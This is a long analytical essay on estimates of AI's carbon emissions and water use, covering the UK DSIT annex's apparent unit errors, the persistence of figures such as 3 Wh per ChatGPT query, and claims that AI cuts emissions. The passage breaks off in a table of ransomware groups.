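Three of the sources that people cite most differently in this argument are the University of Glasgow computer scientist Wim Vanderbauwhede, the climate writer Ketan Joshi, and researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada.

Vanderbauwhede uses scenarios to estimate AI's emissions. In *The Climate Cost of the AI Revolution*, he assumes a hundred very popular AI services and concludes that emissions from training them would probably stay relatively small, so the danger lies in widespread use. In *the real problem with AI*, he includes embodied emissions and focuses on chip production, which he considers by far the largest source of emissions from making a server. For electricity, he uses the world average carbon intensity because data centres are spread around the world.

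He expects little help from cleaner grids. The carbon intensity of electricity is falling, but countries have been adding renewables on top of fossil fuels rather than replacing them, so total emissions don't fall. That was a fair description of the past, but it may be going out of date. Evans reports that, according to the IEA's new outlook, the world's CO2 emissions might have peaked in 2025. The IEA also expects data centres' electricity to become cleaner on average. Kitson reports that their emissions will rise by 70% by 2030 while their electricity use doubles, which means about 15% less carbon per kilowatt-hour.

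Joshi (2026), in *State of AI Climate Impact 2026*, writes that AI is "potentially emitting more across its lifecycle than all international aviation". International aviation emits roughly half a billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so this is possible with a boundary as wide as Kolasi's, but not with de Vries-Gao's, whose highest value is 80 million tonnes. Joshi also expects AI to dwarf both aviation and shipping if present trends continue unchecked. That scenario includes neither new regulation nor the shortages that, according to the IEA, are already slowing construction.

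Joshi's strongest evidence concerns new electricity supply. He finds that fossil fuels account for 70% of the planned power among selected large American projects, compared with 54% for the existing sites in the study of very large American data centres. Kitson reports that the IEA expects gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres by 2030. Joshi's projects are not a random sample, but emissions estimates that assume future data centres will use today's average grid mix are probably too low for the United States.

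Some of his project figures look like maximums. He estimates that 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators bought by the AI company Anthropic would emit about 6 million tonnes a year, which works out at about 400 grams per kilowatt-hour if they run at full power all year. But the IEA says a site that generates its own gas power needs 30% to 70% more capacity than its demand to keep its supply reliable. The generators would then supply 1.0 to 1.3 gigawatts and emit 3.5 to 4.6 million tonnes a year at the same rate per kilowatt-hour. Less efficient generators would emit more.

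Much lower estimates have come from the University of Waterloo. *Watts and Bots* (2025), by Anthony Harding and Waterloo's Juan Moreno-Cruz, estimated that AI would add 896,000 tonnes of CO2 a year in the United States, or 0.02% of the country's emissions. *AI's climate cost may be smaller than we think* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a study from the university and concluded that AI's contribution may be far smaller than many commentators assume.

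That is less than a fortieth of the lower estimate for America's largest data centres alone. Harding and Moreno-Cruz combined data on each industry's economic activity with early estimates of how widely it would adopt AI, and worked out the energy that the extra output would need. They did not add up data centres' electricity use, so their result can't show that data centres emit little.

The Waterloo result is at the low end even among estimates of how AI-driven economic growth could affect energy use. Harding and Moreno-Cruz found an increase of about 0.03% of American energy use a year, or about 0.3% after ten years. The IEA estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. Nearly all of the gap between the two estimates must come from assumptions about how much AI will raise productivity, which nobody can yet measure well.

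Other indirect effects could be larger than anything in the table. Common Dreams reports on an August 2026 study of AI raising productivity in oil, gas and coal production. This effect alone would add 3.3 to 13.3 times as much pollution as data centres now emit. AI could also cut emissions by helping to run power grids and factories, and Koomey and Masanet say it is impossible to know in advance whether AI will increase or decrease net emissions in the long term.

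Forecasts for 2035 differ almost as much as estimates of the present. The IEA projects that data centres will emit around 350 million tonnes that year, about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions. Carbon Pulse's *Data centres could emit 810 MtCO2 annually by 2035, finds new report* (2025) gives a figure more than twice as high. According to Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be 'hundreds of times' higher*, a UK government projection for 2035 implied emissions of less than 2 grams per kilowatt-hour, which would require nearly carbon-free electricity. Neither of the other two forecasts implies electricity close to that clean.

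## Why did a UK government emissions estimate rise about a hundredfold?

In July 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads the UK government's work on AI, estimated that AI computing in the UK would emit at most 0.142 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035. That projection implied that electricity would emit under 2 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. In April 2026 DSIT replaced it with a range of 34 to 123 million tonnes over ten years, which averages 3.4 to 12.3 million tonnes a year, roughly a hundred times the old figures.

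The UK government's original estimate came from a commissioned model and was far too low, whereas the five-car, 3 Wh and bottle-of-water figures came from outsiders who lacked data and were all too high. DSIT has not explained its mistake, but its own chart suggests that the likely cause was a thousandfold error in units. The revised document appears to contain another thousandfold error, which makes its figure for AI's water use far too high.

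### The July 2025 estimate

DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* accompanied the government's plan to expand the country's AI computing. DSIT argued that the UK would soon have too few data centres. The country's data centres had a total capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts in 2024, and in DSIT's highest scenario AI alone would need 11.2 gigawatts by 2035.

DSIT expected this growth to have almost no effect on the climate. It put emissions from AI computing at 0.025 to 0.142 million tonnes of CO2 "by 2035", or less than 0.05% of the UK's projected total. It compared the range to the annual emissions of 5,000 to 23,600 households.

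Within months, there was reason to doubt DSIT's estimate. *Big Tech Data Centres* (2025), a report by the campaign group Foxglove, added up the available emissions figures for planned data centres in England and got 2.7 million tonnes a year. That is 19 times DSIT's maximum, and it excludes the many sites that had published no figure.

### The check that exposed it

On 23 March 2026 Carbon Brief published an analysis that tested DSIT's figure against DSIT's own forecast of demand. It assumed that data centres would run at 90% of capacity on average. Computing equipment with a capacity of 11.2 gigawatts would then use about 88 TWh a year, and dividing the emissions by that electricity gives the carbon intensity:

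$$\frac{0.142 \text{ million tonnes}}{11.2 \text{ GW} \times 0.9 \times 8{,}760 \text{ h}} = \frac{142 \text{ billion g}}{88 \text{ billion kWh}} = 1.6 \text{ g per kWh}$$

The government's target for the whole grid is 50 grams per kilowatt-hour by 2030. Even at that level, the data centres would emit 4.4 million tonnes a year, 31 times DSIT's maximum of 0.142 million tonnes. DSIT gave that maximum for its most pessimistic grid scenario.

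Gas-fired power emits about 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. To stay within 0.142 million tonnes, the data centres could get only 0.4% of their electricity from gas, or about 35 hours' worth a year. The rest of their electricity would have to be emissions-free. There would also have to be no emissions from making the chips and buildings, which DSIT's model was supposed to include.

DSIT's comparison with households was just as implausible. Oliver Hayes of the charity Global Action Plan later told MPs that one gigawatt is the power used by 2 million homes. By that measure, 11.2 gigawatts would supply about 22 million homes, yet DSIT equated the emissions from that capacity with those of 23,600 homes.

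Tim Squirrell, Foxglove's head of strategy, told Carbon Brief the figures were "nonsense". DSIT declined to give Carbon Brief more details of its analysis. After the inquiry, it deleted the emissions assessment and posted a note saying it was updating the modelling.

### The replacement

In a revised annex published on 20 April 2026, DSIT estimated that AI computing will emit 34 to 123 million tonnes between 2025 and 2035, or 0.9% to 3.4% of the UK's projected emissions over the period. DSIT expects emissions to be near the bottom of that range if the government meets its target of generating at least 95% of Great Britain's electricity from clean sources by 2030.

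The revised annex has a much fuller description of the model. According to DSIT, the calculation works like this:

1. The consultancy McKinsey projected how much AI computing the UK will need each year, based on how fast businesses and consumers adopt AI.
2. DSIT converts that demand into a number of AI chips, and the chips into electricity use. It adds the electricity for cooling and networking.
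3. It multiplies the electricity by the carbon intensity of the grid in each year.
4. It adds emissions from making the hardware and building the data centres. It leaves out mining the minerals and disposing of old equipment, for lack of data.

The range comes from combining different assumptions about demand and the grid:

| Scenario | AI demand in 2035 | Assumption about the grid |
|---|---|---|
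| Low | 5.0 GW | Decarbonises roughly in line with the 50-gram target |
| Medium | 7.2 GW | Follows the government's standard emissions factors |
| High | 11.2 GW | Decarbonises too slowly for the UK to reach net zero by 2050 |
| High with decarbonisation | 11.2 GW, with more efficient cooling and networking | Same as the low scenario |

The low scenario has the least computing and the cleanest grid, and the high scenario has the most computing and the dirtiest grid. The difference between 34 and 123 million tonnes therefore doesn't show how much the grid alone affects emissions. The fourth scenario could be used to work that out, but DSIT gives its result only in charts.

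The new totals are at least physically plausible. Adding up AI's share of demand in McKinsey's medium scenario, and assuming the other scenarios follow the same path, gives roughly 260 TWh over the period for the low scenario and 580 TWh for the high one. Emissions would then be about 130 and 210 grams per kilowatt-hour, respectively. Both emissions figures are rough and probably somewhat too high, because the electricity totals leave out cooling.

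In the low scenario, 130 grams is well above the grid intensity assumed after 2030, so manufacturing probably accounts for a large part of the total. DSIT's text does not give manufacturing's share. It also uses "indirect" inconsistently. The methodology defines indirect impacts as those of making hardware and data centres, while the main text also includes power generation.

DSIT has not explained why the estimate changed, beyond stating in its list of changes to the *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) that the content "has been updated to reflect new analysis". When an MP asked how the government would reconcile the new estimates with its carbon budgets, the energy minister Michael Shanks replied that growth in demand was "inherently uncertain" and that a cleaner grid would help. His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Carbon Emissions* (2026), did not mention the old figure.

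In the 2025 annex, DSIT stated that it had commissioned the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics to assess the environmental impacts. In the revised annex, it clarified that a secondee from the firm had worked within DSIT's team and that DSIT was responsible for the results.

### A hundred times or a thousand?

DSIT worded the old estimate as emissions "by 2035", which could mean emissions in that year or the total up to then. The comparison with households' annual emissions suggests a single year, and so does the percentage. DSIT's new figures imply UK emissions of about 360 million tonnes a year, and 0.142 million tonnes is 0.04% of that, which fits "below 0.05%", but would be 0.004% of ten years' emissions.

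| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 estimate, one year (million tonnes) | 0.025 | 0.142 |
| April 2026 estimate, ten years (million tonnes) | 34 | 123 |
| April 2026 estimate, average per year (million tonnes) | 3.4 | 12.3 |
| Ten-year total divided by the old figure | 1,360 | 866 |
| Yearly average divided by the old figure | 136 | 87 |

Some outlets printed a figure of "136,000 percent", which comes from dividing 34 by 0.025 to get 1,360. That calculation compares ten years of emissions with one. The incident database entry for the case, OECD's *UK Government Underestimates AI Data Center Carbon Emissions by Over 100-Fold* (2026), makes the same mistake by describing both figures as covering the next decade, although the ratio in its headline is more defensible. Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* (2026) makes a better comparison, noting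 that the earlier numbers "appear to have been annual" and putting the increase at around a hundredfold.

The hundredfold figure is rough because it compares an average year with 2035, and DSIT expects emissions to be falling by the end of the period.

The chart in the 2025 annex suggests another explanation, that the text may have misstated the units. The chart covers 2025 to 2035, and its vertical axis runs to 160,000 with the label "Thousands CO2". If the tallest bar was 142,000 tonnes, it matches the 0.142 million tonnes in the text. But if the label was right and the bar was 142,000 *thousand* tonnes, the model's result was 142 million tonnes over the decade, and the bottom of the range was 25 million tonnes.

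Those totals are close to the new range of 34 to 123 million tonnes. They would also resolve the problem of impossibly clean electricity, since 142 million tonnes over the high scenario's 580 TWh is about 250 grams per kilowatt-hour. The most likely explanation is therefore that the model was roughly right from the start, and that someone at DSIT mistook thousands of tonnes for tonnes and a ten-year total for a single year's. DSIT has not confirmed this, and it may have changed the model as well. If this explanation is correct, the "new analysis" lowered the top of the range by only about 13%, and nearly all of the apparent rise came from correcting the unit.

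### Half a trillion cubic metres of water

The revised annex puts the water that AI computing in the UK will consume in 2035 at "0.1–0.5 trillion cubic metres". A comparison with other figures shows that this can't be right:

| Quantity | Billion cubic metres a year |
|---|---|
| AI in the UK in 2035, according to DSIT | 100–500 |
| All water use in the UK | Less than about 13 |
| Water withdrawn for AI worldwide in 2027 (Li and colleagues) | 4.2–6.6 |
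| 88 TWh of computing at 1.5 litres per kWh | 0.13 |
| All UK data centres in 2030 (Water UK) | 0.007 |

The UK total is inferred from another government publication, *AI's thirst for water* (2025), which describes 6.6 billion cubic metres as more than half of the country's water use. On DSIT's figures, AI would consume at least 8 to 38 times as much water as the whole UK uses now. *Will data centres drink us dry?*, by the policy writer Dumitriu (2026), assumes the 1.5 litres for the most water-hungry kind of cooling. The last row is a forecast by the water companies' trade association, which Full Fact reported as 19.8 million litres a day.

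DSIT probably meant billions. Its chart of water use is labelled in millions of cubic metres, so bars of 100 to 500 would stand for 0.1 to 0.5 billion. That range includes the 0.13 billion for 88 TWh of computing. The chart's title also describes cumulative use from 2025 to 2035, whereas the text describes use in 2035 alone.

The water-use error was already in the 2025 annex before the revision. The annex put cumulative water use by 2035 at 1.6 trillion cubic metres, or 160 billion a year. The sentence before it gave a worldwide figure of 4.2 to 6.6 billion for 2027, so the UK's AI would have needed at least 24 times as much water as AI worldwide. If DSIT had the units wrong for both emissions and water, it made emissions a thousand times too small and water use a thousand times too large.

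DSIT did not catch the water error when it replaced the emissions figures. Its list of changes, amended on 23 April, repeated the figures in trillions of cubic metres and still contained them in June. Reporters missed the error too. Bambridge (2026), in *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold*, wrote that the water forecast had risen from 1 trillion cubic metres in 2035 to between 0.1 and 0.5 trillion a year. The old figure was a ten-year total, and neither figure is possible.

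Campaigners who were right about the emissions made a large mistake about water. Global Action Plan, which worked with Foxglove on the list of planned data centres, estimated that one site in Cambridgeshire could use 250 million litres a year. It said this was about 8% of the shortage of 800 million litres a day that the East of England faces by 2050. As Dumitriu points out, 250 million litres a year is 0.685 million a day, or 0.086% of the shortage, so the charity's percentage was almost 100 times too high.

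### Two borrowed figures

DSIT also writes in the revised annex that energy use per ChatGPT prompt "has fallen by a factor of 10 since 2023", citing Epoch AI's 2025 re-estimate. But Epoch AI's figure was lower mainly because the old estimate had assumed unrealistically long answers, so DSIT has presented what was mostly the correction of a mistake as an improvement in efficiency.

DSIT uses the claim to support its point that efficiency partly offsets rising demand. The mistake may not affect the emissions estimate, since DSIT takes its demand projections from McKinsey and doesn't list the tenfold fall among the inputs.

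In both versions of the annex, DSIT also writes that "AI-optimised" data centres will use more than 945 TWh worldwide by 2030. This misstates the IEA's figure, which was for all data centres, including those that host ordinary websites and business software.

### Stress tests and forecasts

Besides checking DSIT's arithmetic, Carbon Brief calculated what the data centres would emit if they got various shares of their electricity from gas. With 5% gas, 11.2 gigawatts of data centres would emit about 2 million tonnes a year. With heavy use of gas, they would emit more than 30 million, about as much as Denmark. Carbon Brief then repeated the calculation for 21.8 gigawatts, which is the existing 1.8 plus the 20 gigawatts of projects that the energy regulator Ofgem says have secured investment. The highest result was about 70 million tonnes a year, nearly 500 times DSIT's maximum.

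In the trade press, Data Centre Review's *The Government got data centre emissions wrong* called DSIT's estimate "laughably inaccurate", but argued that the headline "hundreds of times higher" rested on a scenario rather than a forecast. The magazine called assuming a large share of gas "a perfectly fair stress test", but said this doesn't show that such an outcome is likely. It also objected to comparing DSIT's 11.2 gigawatts for AI alone with Ofgem's 20 gigawatts for all data centres. Carbon Brief had acknowledged that the two were not directly comparable.

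The magazine is right about the high cases, but Carbon Brief's criticism of DSIT does not depend on them, because the old estimate is too low even if the grid meets the government's target. DSIT's revised average of 3.4 to 12.3 million tonnes a year also falls between Carbon Brief's 5% case and its Denmark case, although the comparison is rough because DSIT's average includes years with much less computing.

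The revised estimate may overstate the UK's own emissions. DSIT bases it on demand for AI computing, which it expects to reach 5.0 to 11.2 gigawatts in 2035. In the same annex, it projects that the AI data centres built in the UK will reach only 3.6 to 8.2 gigawatts. Companies would have to do the remaining quarter or so of the computing abroad or not at all, so it would not add to UK emissions.

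Industry witnesses expect even less building. At an Environmental Audit Committee hearing on 10 June, recorded in *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK* (2026), Matt Evans of the trade association techUK called some of the demand figures "laughable" and estimated that powering the 50 gigawatts or more of proposed data centres would cost about £75 billion a year. Dawn Childs, who runs a data-centre company, said developers would not build large AI data centres in the UK because electricity is too expensive. Both have a commercial interest in calming fears about the industry, but the price of electricity is a real obstacle. Hayes replied that several sites of 600 megawatts to 1 gigawatt were already in the planning system.

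Data centres are more likely to use gas power than DSIT's original figure allowed for. Hayes told the committee that the developers of a site near Beaconsfield were proposing to generate 300 megawatts from gas instead of connecting to the grid. Running at 90% of capacity, those generators would emit about 0.9 million tonnes a year, more than six times DSIT's original maximum for all AI data centres in the country combined. The developers had not yet applied for permission.

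In October 2026 the government published a voluntary agreement for data-centre developers. The briefing for MPs *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agreement will let "exceptionally strategic" sites run their own generators, such as gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection.

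## Did the corrections reach the people who had heard the original figures?

DSIT deleted its emissions figure after Carbon Brief asked about it, and published a new one within a month of Carbon Brief's analysis. It could do that because the figure came from one document that the department controlled. By the time researchers revised the claims about five cars and ten Google searches, banks, newspapers and public bodies had copied them into documents that neither Strubell nor de Vries could change.

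The corrections have reached only some readers. In April 2025, more than half of a sample of news articles about ChatGPT's energy use still said that a query uses 3 Wh or ten times as much energy as a Google search. The IEA has since dropped the claim, but other publishers still repeat it, sometimes with new errors. Weakly supported figures in AI's favour have also persisted. In 2025 Google was still using an estimate that AI could cut the world's emissions by 5% to 10%, which consultants had based on their experience with clients.

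### A hundred news articles

The best measurement comes from Luccioni and colleagues. One of them, Theo Alves da Costa, searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and sorted 100 articles published up to 11 April 2025:

| What the article gave | Share |
|---|---|
| 3 Wh per query, or ten times a Google search | 53% |
| Another precise figure for a query | 22% |
| Only worldwide figures for data centres | 11% |
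| Other topics, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek | 8% |
| An explicit call for transparency or caution | 5% |

The first two rows add up to the 75% of articles that, according to the team, gave an energy figure for a query without mentioning uncertainty or citing its source. The team suspects that most of the 22% had expressed the same 3 Wh in terms of light bulbs or households. Separately, 9% of the articles repeated the five-car claim.

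The study shows how common the old figure was, but not whether the correction had any effect. Epoch AI had published its re-estimate only two months earlier, and the team does not give the articles' dates, so many of the 53 may have appeared before the correction. The team used one search engine on one date and has no earlier count for comparison. Its search phrase also favours articles that give a number. Even a random sample of 100 articles would leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points on the 53%.

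The description of the 75% is also too harsh on some journalists. The team's example of an article with the ten-times claim, a Euronews piece by Trindade Pereira, credited EPRI. Some of the 75% therefore did name a source, though EPRI had only repeated the number.

The five-car claim is a better test of whether corrections work. Google researchers cut that estimate to 3.2 tonnes in April 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later. Almost all articles about ChatGPT's energy use therefore came after the correction, and nine of them still repeated the claim. That is a small number, and by then the claim understated the emissions from training the largest models.

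Specialists also leave corrections out. Luccioni and colleagues explain that the five-car figure described a rare kind of job, but do not mention that Google later put that job's emissions 88 times lower. Their paper, which Strubell co-wrote, cites Google's study for other purposes. It also criticises the sources of the 3 Wh figure without mentioning Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh.

### Who changed the number

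The IEA spread the 2.9 Wh figure in January 2024. An article on the OECD's AI policy site reports that the agency's *Electricity 2025* and *Energy and AI* reports avoid the ten-times claim. According to Ritchie, the IEA has since quoted the companies' own figures of 0.24 and 0.34 Wh, alongside tests of open models. In 2026 the IEA added that video, reasoning and agent requests can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text requests.

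A United Nations University report has brought a similar figure to newspaper readers. *AI is an energy and water hog* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, compares the electricity used for a text answer to that of an efficient light bulb left on for two and a half minutes. A 10-watt bulb would use about 0.4 Wh in that time. The story compares a complex video to 42 hours of the same bulb, about 1,000 times as much electricity.

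The lower figure did not change the advice. Luccioni and Kaveh Madani, a co-author of the UN report, both told the Associated Press that people should use AI less, and Luccioni suggested using a cookbook for recipes. Skipping ten answers a day, at 0.4 Wh each, would save an average American household about 0.014% of its electricity. Luccioni was talking about habits and about companies adding AI to everything, so her argument doesn't depend on that saving.

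*Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, an October newsletter (Adolf, 2026), puts an ordinary answer at about a third of a watt-hour and links to Altman, Google and Epoch AI. The correction also reached DSIT, though its April 2026 annex presents it as a gain in efficiency.

### Where the old claim survives

The World Economic Forum's *How much energy is needed to power your ChatGPT conversation?*, an undated video page, repeats the ten-times claim and attributes it to "ChatGPT itself". A chatbot bases its answers on text that people have written or web pages it looks up, not on meter readings from OpenAI's data centres, so it is likely to repeat a claim that appears in many articles.

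In 2026 PA Life, a British magazine for personal assistants, reported a new ratio, with a medium-length GPT-5 prompt using "over fifty times" as much energy as a Google search. It compared the University of Rhode Island's estimate of about 18.9 Wh per prompt with 0.3 Wh per search, which is Google's figure from 2009. People had spent two years disputing the chatbot figure in the old comparison, but the search figure had stayed in use without an update.

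The figures in Gadget Review's *AI Nightmare Power Appetite* are the furthest from the originals. It puts a ChatGPT query at 0.3 kilowatt-hours, ten times a Google search. That is 100 times de Vries's figure and 1,000 times Epoch AI's. At that rate, the 2.5 billion daily ChatGPT requests reported in the Associated Press story would use about 274 TWh a year, more than half of the electricity used by all the world's data centres. Most likely, someone wrote kilowatt-hours instead of watt-hours. The article is undated but mentions President Trump speeding up permits for data centres, so it probably appeared in 2025 or later.

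Sometimes the same article reported both the figure and a criticism of it. *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026), published on the technology site TechRadar in November 2026, repeated Google's water figure but described it in the headline as "not the whole truth". Its summary says the real figure is "far higher" once the water used by power stations is counted. That is fair as a ratio, but the total is still only about a millilitre.

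These cases come from searches for people still using the figures, so they show that people still make the old claim but not how often. Repeating the 2025 count and recording each article's date would show whether the share of articles making that claim has fallen.

Scientists also keep citing some papers long after journals have retracted them, but AI's energy figures are only loosely comparable. When a journal retracts a paper, it puts a notice on the original. Nobody retracted the 2019 paper or de Vries's article, and there was no reason to, because both were estimates with stated assumptions. A careful journalist who checks the original may therefore find no sign that anyone has revised its estimate. Hao's correction of the water comparison in *Empire of AI* was easier to deliver because she could change the sentence in her own book.

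### A tenth of the world's emissions

The best-known estimate in AI's favour is that it could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030, roughly as much as the European Union emits. Luccioni's team and the climate writer Ketan Joshi both traced the estimate to Boston Consulting Group.

1. In 2021 BCG published the estimate. It was based on the firm's experience of using AI to improve its clients' operations, and BCG did not show how it got from those projects to the whole world.
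2. In 2023 BCG published another report, which Google had commissioned. According to Luccioni and colleagues, it gave more detail about the kinds of project but still no calculation of the global total.
3. Late that year, Google's chief sustainability officer used the claim in a co-written op-ed. Journalists and some academics then quoted it, as Taft (2026), in *Big Tech Says Generative AI Will Save the Planet, Without Much Proof*, reported for WIRED.
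4. In April 2025 Google used it again, in a policy roadmap for the European Union, according to Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*.

Google's version of the sentence began with "research shows", which suggests much firmer evidence than a consultancy's experience with its clients. BCG's original analysis also came out a year before ChatGPT, so it could not have drawn on experience with today's chatbots or accounted for their energy use.

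The origin of the BCG figure matters because the figure is so large. Kolasi and Damiani estimate AI's own footprint at 660 million tonnes, or 1.2% of the world's emissions, which implies a world total of about 55 billion tonnes. The BCG figure, five to ten per cent of that total, is 2.8 to 5.5 billion tonnes. That is at least four times Kolasi and Damiani's estimate, which is the highest of the recent ones. Anyone who accepts the BCG figure would therefore conclude that AI is good for the climate, whichever recent estimate of its footprint is right.

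Luccioni and colleagues object that a few projects cannot represent global emissions. To calculate avoided emissions properly, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the technology, trace the technology's consequences, and allow for rebound effects such as Jevons's paradox. Published standards already set out these steps.

Google's claim about its Solar API shows why it matters to compare a technology's effects with what would have happened without it. The tool uses image recognition to estimate how much solar power a roof could produce. In its 2025 environmental report, Google estimated that the tool would help its partners cut emissions by 6 million tonnes, about 6,000 times what running the tool emitted. Joshi found in the footnotes that this figure counted all the emissions avoided by the solar panels, including panels that people would have installed anyway. If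 one installation in a hundred happened only because of the tool, the saving would be 60,000 tonnes, still about 60 times the tool's own emissions. The tool could therefore be well worth running even though the claim exaggerates its effect.

### Joshi's review of 154 claims

Joshi collected 154 written claims that AI cuts emissions from eight prominent documents. For each he recorded the kind of AI and the strongest evidence cited:

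| Strongest evidence cited | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic paper | 26% |
| Company website or report | 29% |
| News media, campaign groups, institutions or unpublished papers | 8% |
| None | 36% |

Even the IEA's report, which drew on many academic papers, had some weak citations. Its source for the claim that AI tools can avoid up to 50% of the material wasted in construction was the website of a company that sells cost estimates. Its source for the claim that AI had cut the Carnival cruise line's fuel use by 5% was a website that names no human authors.

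Of the 154 claims, 150 were about what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as forecasting wind power or spotting changes in satellite images. The other four, all from a 2023 Microsoft document, involved general-purpose generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. Joshi found no example of a consumer chatbot that had led to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions. He cites Schneider Electric projections in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030. He concludes that the benefits of one technology cannot justify the emissions of another, since power companies don't need chatbots to forecast the wind.

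That argument is stronger than the percentages, which are based on only eight documents. Four are Microsoft's, two are chapters of the same IEA report, one is Google's, and the last is a paper by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues. Joshi also counts generative AI built for a narrow purpose as traditional, so the 97% includes some systems that others would class with chatbots.

Joshi checked whether each claim cited evidence, not whether it was true. He also left out the mathematical models behind the largest claims, including the IEA's and Stern's, though he argues that weak examples cast doubt on models built from them. His conclusion that the case for a net benefit "lacks any credible basis" is stronger than this evidence supports. He acknowledges that some claims rest on published, measured cuts in emissions.

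The companies have said little in reply. Google told the Guardian that it had a "robust substantiation process" for its estimates. Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not respond, according to e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*, a repost of the newspaper's article. On its sustainability site in 2026, Google is more cautious than in its "research shows" claim, writing that it hopes AI will be good for the planet overall but that "success is not guaranteed".

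According to Joshi (2026), in *NVIDIA'S AI Climate hoax*, Nvidia claims there is a "consensus" that AI will be a net benefit for the climate. The company did not answer Joshi's request for comment before his deadline. He and eight campaign groups calculated that emissions from a year's use of Nvidia's AI products are comparable to those of Russia's state-owned coal company. Nvidia does not disclose emissions from the use of its products, so this is another outside estimate presented through a vivid comparison.

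### How 26% became 74%

Joshi's review criticised badly supported numbers, but a briefing on it soon introduced another. *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax*, published by Climate Action Against Disinformation, one of the groups that commissioned the review, had the headline finding that 74% of the industry's claims were "unproven". The review had found that 26% of the claims cited published papers, and the group counted all the others as unproven. But those others include claims that cited company reports, institutions or unpublished papers, and any of them could be true.

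By April the description of the figure had changed again. Global Warming Is Real's *How Big Tech Greenwashes AI's Climate Benefits* (2026) reported that Joshi had found 74% of big technology companies' claims to be a "hoax". Joshi had found that 74% of the claims did not cite a published paper, and this became "a hoax" in two steps over about two months. He had used that word in his title, but his categories were kinds of evidence, and none was "hoax" or "false". The article also attributed all 154 statements to technology companies, though some came from the IEA and from Stern's paper.

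### Emissions that AI enables

AI can also raise emissions outside the data centre, because fossil fuel companies use it to find deposits and extract more from them. Joshi mentions this in one sentence without a figure. The August 2026 study that Common Dreams reported estimates these emissions at 3.3 to 13.3 times what data centres now emit. If its baseline was close to the IEA's 182 million tonnes for 2025, that would be about 0.6 to 2.4 billion tonnes. The top of that range is a little below the bottom of BCG's claimed saving.

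The two figures don't cancel out, because neither is a measurement, but both need the same checks. Google should not take credit for solar panels that people would have installed anyway, and an estimate of the harm from extra oil has to subtract the oil that other producers would have sold if the extra oil had stayed in the ground. If AI makes extraction cheaper, the rebound effect raises emissions, because cheaper fuel encourages people to burn more.

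Joshi's distinction between traditional and generative AI applies here too. Oil companies were using machine learning to interpret geological surveys long before ChatGPT, which he would class as traditional AI. Oil exploration therefore can't be counted against chatbots, just as wind forecasts can't be counted in their favour, except where companies use generative systems for the work. A total for all AI should include both, but most net-benefit claims include only the savings.

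### Why do the figures last?

The best-supported explanation is that nobody had published an official figure. OpenAI published nothing on the energy use of a query until Altman's one sentence in June 2025, so journalists had few numbers to choose from. Once the companies published figures, the IEA and Adolf adopted them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 without an energy figure, PA Life again used an outside estimate. These are only a few cases, and Epoch AI's re-estimate appeared shortly before the companies' figures, so it isn't clear which had more influence.

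Respected institutions also helped the claim persist by copying it. A reporter who checked it against the IEA or EPRI would have found it confirmed, although both had taken it from de Vries. The IEA left the claim out of later reports, but it remained in the old one.

Some evidence suggests that people remember the comparison rather than the measurement. The World Economic Forum repeated "ten times" without the watt-hours, and Gadget Review repeated the ratio but got the watt-hours wrong by a factor of 100. The BCG estimate came with a comparison to the European Union's emissions. But nobody has compared these figures with the less vivid ones that people forgot, so vividness may matter less than it seems. The idea that round numbers last longer is a guess. So is the OECD article's suggestion of an "illusory truth effect", the tendency to believe a statement after hearing it repeatedly. Psychologists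 have found this effect in experiments, but the article offers no evidence that it influenced the analysts and journalists in this case.

Organisations' interests explain the use of some figures better than others. Google commissioned a report repeating the 5% to 10% estimate and then used it for lobbying, and a campaign group turned 26% into 74% in a briefing on a report it had helped to commission. In both cases, the figure suited the organisation using it. The ten-times claim is harder to explain this way, because the bodies that repeated it had little in common. The World Economic Forum's Centre for AI Excellence, for example, repeated it in a video but has no obvious reason to make chatbots look wasteful.

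## Do the same checks work on figures for other AI risks?

The famous energy figures went wrong in a few recurring ways, and each suggests a check that readers can make without any equipment:

1. Trace the figure back to the measurement or guess it began with. The 3 Wh ChatGPT query began with a remark about money.
2. Find out what the researchers counted. The five cars' worth of carbon came from a search through thousands of designs, which headlines described as training one model.
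3. Ask how widely the values vary around a typical one. Multiplying up a median request missed about 70% of the simulated university's electricity.
4. Ask what else could make a count rise or fall. The IEA seemed to have two totals for 2022 because only one included cryptocurrency mining.

People also put numbers on other risks from AI, including cybercrime, unemployment and the loss of human control. The checks work well on many of those numbers, and the first check alone was enough to discredit a widely repeated claim about ransomware. They work much less well on the most serious risks, because nobody can measure those directly, the way a meter measures electricity use.

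### Do 80% of ransomware attacks use AI?

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues dated 10 April 2025, attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. Two of the four researchers belonged to a cybersecurity group at MIT's business school, Sloan, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity vendor.

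The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 attacks. The paper's list of ten ransomware groups shows where both numbers came from:

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Among the 2,272? |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
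| FunkSec | 74 | Yes |
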